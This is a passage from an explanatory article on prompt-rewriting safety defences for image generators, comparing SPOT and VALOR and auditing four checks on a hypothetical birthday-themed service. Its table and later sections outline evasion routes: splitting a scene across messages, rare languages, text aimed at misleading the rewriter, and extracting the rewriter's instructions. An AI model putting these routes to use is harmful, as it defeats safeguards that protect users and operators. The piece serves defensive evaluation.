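The study also tested having the language model rewrite every prompt. On prompts about social norms, this made 97.3% of the pictures safe, compared with 96.8% for the full system and 91.5% with no defence. But rewriting everything changed every harmless prompt, while the full system changed only 6.5% of them. So in this test the rewriting accounted for the improvement in safety, and the detectors mainly kept harmless prompts from being changed.

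Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, begin with a limit that applies to any such system. Suppose a prompt produces forbidden pictures with probability u, and the service wants to bring this down to τ. Then the mix of pictures has to change by at least

u − τ,

measured as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new mixes give to any one set of pictures. If a request to the birthday service produces a party 60% of the time and the service will tolerate 5%, the mix must change by at least 0.55. A request that is already below 5% needs no change, so a good rewriter should alter only the risky ones.

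SPOT has a language model propose 16 rewrites x′ of a request x and picks the one with the lowest score

d(x, x′) + 20 × max(0, û(x′) − τ),

where d is the difference in meaning and û is the model's estimate of how unsafe the rewrite is. It can repeat this up to three times. The image model then draws the result, and a separate vision model judges the picture. If the picture fails, the process starts again.

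In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three sets of harmful prompts, SPOT reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 36–52% to 4–6%, while VALOR reduced it to 16–18%. SPOT left 97.7% of 3,000 everyday captions unchanged, compared with 92.4% for VALOR.

SPOT is less suitable for a public service than it looks from these figures, for two reasons. First, it instructs the language model to make scenes cheerful enough for very young children, even if that changes the original mood. This drawback wouldn't show up with everyday captions, but someone illustrating a ghost story would notice it. Second, when SPOT runs out of attempts, as it did for 3.6% of prompts, it returns the last picture even though it failed the check. A service that expects attackers should refuse at that point.

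#### Did anyone attack these rewriters?

Both teams tested their systems against existing attacks, none of which targeted the rewriter. VALOR removed at least 98% of the harmful content in its tests, and SPOT's unsafe rate rose from 4% to at most 6%. The attacks replaced suspicious words or added strings of characters tuned to mislead a filter or the image model. A rewriter is well placed to defeat the tuned strings, because rewording the request probably destroys them.

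An attacker could instead write text meant to influence the rewriter, or spread the scene over a conversation. Neither study tests these attacks. In SPOT, the same language model writes the candidates and estimates their safety, so a request that misled it could affect both steps. The finished picture would still have to pass a safety check, as it would in VALOR.

Other work points to limits that don't depend on misleading the rewriter. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) found that rewriting by GPT-5.4 cleaned up direct harmful requests far better than harmful wording meant to appear in the image. A rewriter is expected to keep the words a user wants on a sign or poster. *DiSCO* (2026) adds that harm can come from what the image model learned in training, which changing the prompt doesn't remove.

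### An audit of the birthday service

Suppose the birthday service now has four checks. The first compares the newest message with a list of English words. The second runs after the rewrite and uses a capable language model to read the whole conversation and the revised prompt. The third compares the encoder's numbers with those for known birthday scenes, and the fourth checks the finished picture for a party. The table gives the expected results, based on the evidence on each attack.

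| Request | Word list | Language model after the rewrite | Encoder check | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A girl turning six, with all her friends", plus a demand to leave the text unchanged | Misses | Probably catches | Uncertain | Catches if a party appears |
| A party that is not a birthday party | Catches | Misses | Probably catches | Probably catches |
| A birthday party, in a rare language | Misses | Catches if the translation is sound | Catches if the translation is sound | Probably catches |
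| Cake, candles and paper hats in one prompt | Misses | Catches if it infers the scene | Uncertain | Probably catches |
| The same scene over four messages | Misses | Catches if it infers the scene | Uncertain | Probably catches |
| A parent's note about Saturday, which the image model fills with party plans | Misses | Probably misses | Misses | Catches only if it reads the writing |

The second row is unusual because the crude word list does better than the language model. But the word list would also refuse a parent who honestly wanted some other kind of party, so it is still better for the rewriter to leave the excluded thing out of the revised prompt.

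If the service could run only one check, it should choose the output filter, which has a chance of working in every row of the table. But it would then have to generate each image before refusing it. Having the language model check requests first would avoid generating many of those images, and would catch some parties that the output filter misses.

The number of attacks that get past both checks depends on whether the checks fail on the same requests. Suppose the language model misses 30% of disguised requests and the output filter misses 20%. If their failures are unrelated, 6% of the requests get past both. If the filter fails only on requests that the language model also missed, 20% get past both. In OpenAI's Images 2.0 test, 27 forbidden pictures got through, compared with the roughly 20 that would have if the failures had been unrelated. The birthday service would have to run both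 checks on the same set of attacks to measure its own rate.

A request that extracts the rewriter's instructions would probably pass all four checks, so the service would need a fifth to stop that leak.
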